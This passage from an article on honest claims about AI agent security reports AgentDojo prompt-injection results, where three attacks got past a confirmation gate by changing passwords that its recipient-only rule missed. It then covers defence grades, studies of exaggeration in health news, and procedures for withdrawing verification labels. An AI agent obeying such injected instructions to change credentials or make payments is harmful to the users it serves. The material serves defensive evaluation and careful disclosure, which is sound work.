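| Confirmation gate and detail check | 3 | 0.5% |

Neither zero survived. The difference between 3 and 11 also falls just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.056).

All three attacks that got past the gate changed a password. The gate treated password changes as high-risk, but its rule checked only the recipient, and a password change has no recipient. Yin classes these attacks as outside the defence's operating domain and says that the guarantee held inside that domain. That reasoning is fair if the vendor wrote the domain down beforehand. Otherwise, a vendor could reclassify any successful attack as out of scope. On AgentDojo's three other sets of tasks, the gate did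 not significantly improve results. In the Slack tasks, attacks succeeded slightly more often with it (8.8%) than without any defence (7.9%).

Yin grades defences by what their guarantee is based on. L0 relies on the model's own statements, L1 on fixed rules, and L2 on recorded facts. L3 and L4 are for mechanisms that can be complete for one property or one domain, and L5, completeness for everything, is impossible. A higher grade means a firmer basis for whatever the defence covers, but it may cover very little. A buyer could easily mistake the grades for a ranking of how well defences work. In Yin's first experiment, the check on details, graded L3, let through 6.7% of attacks when used alone, while the confirmation gate, graded L1/L2, let through none.

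The grades are not yet a validated scale. Yin built both the first test environment and the defences, and only AI models from a single family checked the grading. But the central argument doesn't depend on the grades. A buyer can't tell from a score of zero what would change it, such as a new model or a new kind of attack. Both Yin's grades and Metere's levels leave out the property, which the buyer most needs to know. This is why the rewritten sales claim above gives the number of attacks, what stopped them and how many ordinary tasks still worked. Its figures match those for Yin's gate.

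### Whether careful wording survives

Careful wording does little good if journalists and marketers broaden the claim anyway. Nobody appears to have tested whether they do this with AI verification claims, but researchers have studied the question in health news.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) covers 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, the scientific papers behind them, and 668 news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the scientific paper. For example, a press release might say that wine causes a disease when the paper reported only that wine drinkers have more of it.

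| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the press release did | News stories that had it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases were not significantly more likely to get into the news. For claims about causes, 57% of exaggerated releases led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others. The sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to about 20 percentage points. The study was also observational, so some papers may have led both press officers and journalists to make the same mistake.

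Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine UK press offices. They assigned 312 press releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a study that only found a correlation. For the second, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change of wording. The press offices could reject any suggestion. The team then examined 2,257 news items.

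In the randomised comparison, news headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with the suggestion and 52% without, a small but statistically significant difference. The differences for main claims (62% and 60%) and explicit statements (15% and 10%) were not significant. An effect was hard to detect because many press offices had already become careful, so the final press release headlines hardly differed between groups (76% matched the evidence with the suggestion and 70% without).

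Adams and colleagues also sorted the press releases by what they finally contained:

| Wording in the press release | News that had it, if the press release did | News that had it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| Explicit statement about cause and effect | 20% | Under 1% |

These differences are much larger, but this comparison was no longer randomised, so the careful press releases may have differed in other ways. Neither analysis found that careful wording reduced coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of press releases got into the news with or without the suggested headlines and claims.

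Press officers also seem able to change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found exaggerated causal claims in 28% of the press releases it sampled from 2014 and 13% of those from 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their study. The samples were small, and the fall could have other causes.

These results give an AI company good reason to word its own announcement accurately, and some reason to expect that this won't reduce its press coverage. They don't show that a narrow claim sells as well as a broad one, because university press offices aren't trying to win a contract and a brochure reaches its reader without a journalist in between. The studies also measured whether wording reached the news, not whether people understood it, and few readers know what a harness is, though most know the difference between "may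 cause" and "causes".

### Readers who skip the qualifications

A marketing manager might object that none of this matters because people read only the first few words. The trial partly supports this objection, because when a press release included an explicit statement about cause and effect, four out of five news items left it out.

It helps to name what was verified in the subject of the sentence, where it is harder to drop by accident than in a qualifier. A journalist can cut "provided that only the harness holds the payment key" without noticing that the claim has changed. Turning "refund limit verified" into "agent verified" requires replacing the noun, and an editor has a chance to catch that. Someone who reads only the first three words of "Refund limit verified for harness 2.3" still learns something true.

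The qualifications should stay, because some people read them, including the buyer's engineers and lawyers. They also seem to do little harm. Adams and colleagues cite related research in which caveats made readers see the scientists as less confident but did not lower their interest. Probably nobody would keep reading a brochure with ten caveats, so the pattern includes only one exclusion and the sheet lists the rest.

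### Correcting or withdrawing a label

Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts" because verified code may lose its guarantees when someone modifies it. A label can also become false when nobody has touched the verified code. What has to happen depends on what changed:

| Change | Claim about the refund check | Claims about the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Keep it, unless the new model needs new harness code | Withdraw test results until someone repeats the tests |
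| New tool or login | Keep it | Suspend any claim that the check is the only route to payments |
| New harness version or settings | Suspend it until the proof passes again | Suspend those that rely on the check, and repeat the affected tests |
| Mistake in the theorem | Withdraw it and correct past statements | Withdraw those that relied on the theorem |

Hsu and colleagues want each record to list in advance which changes void it and which require repeating only some of the tests. They also consider the opposite default, in which a record expires after a set number of days unless someone renews it. Expiry suits agents well, because a company may not notice that its supplier has updated the model. For a bank that builds many agents on one shared platform, they propose that if the platform's own record fails, the record of every agent that relies on it should be void too. A vendor that sells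 the same harness to 200 shops should likewise withdraw all 200 labels if the harness's record fails.

The procedure itself can be short:

1. Suspend the label when the change goes live. The software that builds each release can do this automatically by comparing version numbers. The label could then read "Refund limit: proved for harness 2.3. You are running 2.4, which we are checking."
2. Run the proof again, repeat the tests, or check the assumptions, depending on the change.
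3. If the claim still holds, reissue the label with the new version and date. If it doesn't, narrow the claim or withdraw it.
4. Tell everyone who received the old claim, and keep the old label in a public record with the dates when it applied.

A vendor that withdraws "proved" shouldn't replace it with "tested" unless it has tested the current version. Metere's scheme avoids that mistake, but its response to a failed proof can be too weak. The runtime repeats the proof checks whenever it loads a skill marked FORMAL. It refuses the skill if the scripts' effects have changed, but if another proof check fails, it only lowers the skill to DECLARED. At that level the runtime still approves every listed payment without asking anyone. A shop that wants a failed proof to have consequences should lower the skill to UNVERIFIED.

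Withdrawing a label is harder while an agent is working. If a signer loses authority mid-session, Metere thinks the runtime should remove that signer's skills at the next action it checks, but lists the details as an open problem. The shop can at least stop the agent and restart it without the skill.

If the label was wrong while customers could see it, the vendor also owes them a correction with dates and consequences:

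> Correction, 5 December 2026. From 12 to 30 November we displayed "refund limit formally verified" beside version 2.4 of our harness. Our proof covered only version 2.3. Version 2.4 runs two copies at busy times, which together could approve up to $4,000 a day instead of $2,000. If you used version 2.4 in that period, we recommend comparing your refunds with your daily limit.

The vendor should publish this where the badge was and send it to every buyer who received the old questionnaire answer, since they may have approved the agent because of that answer.
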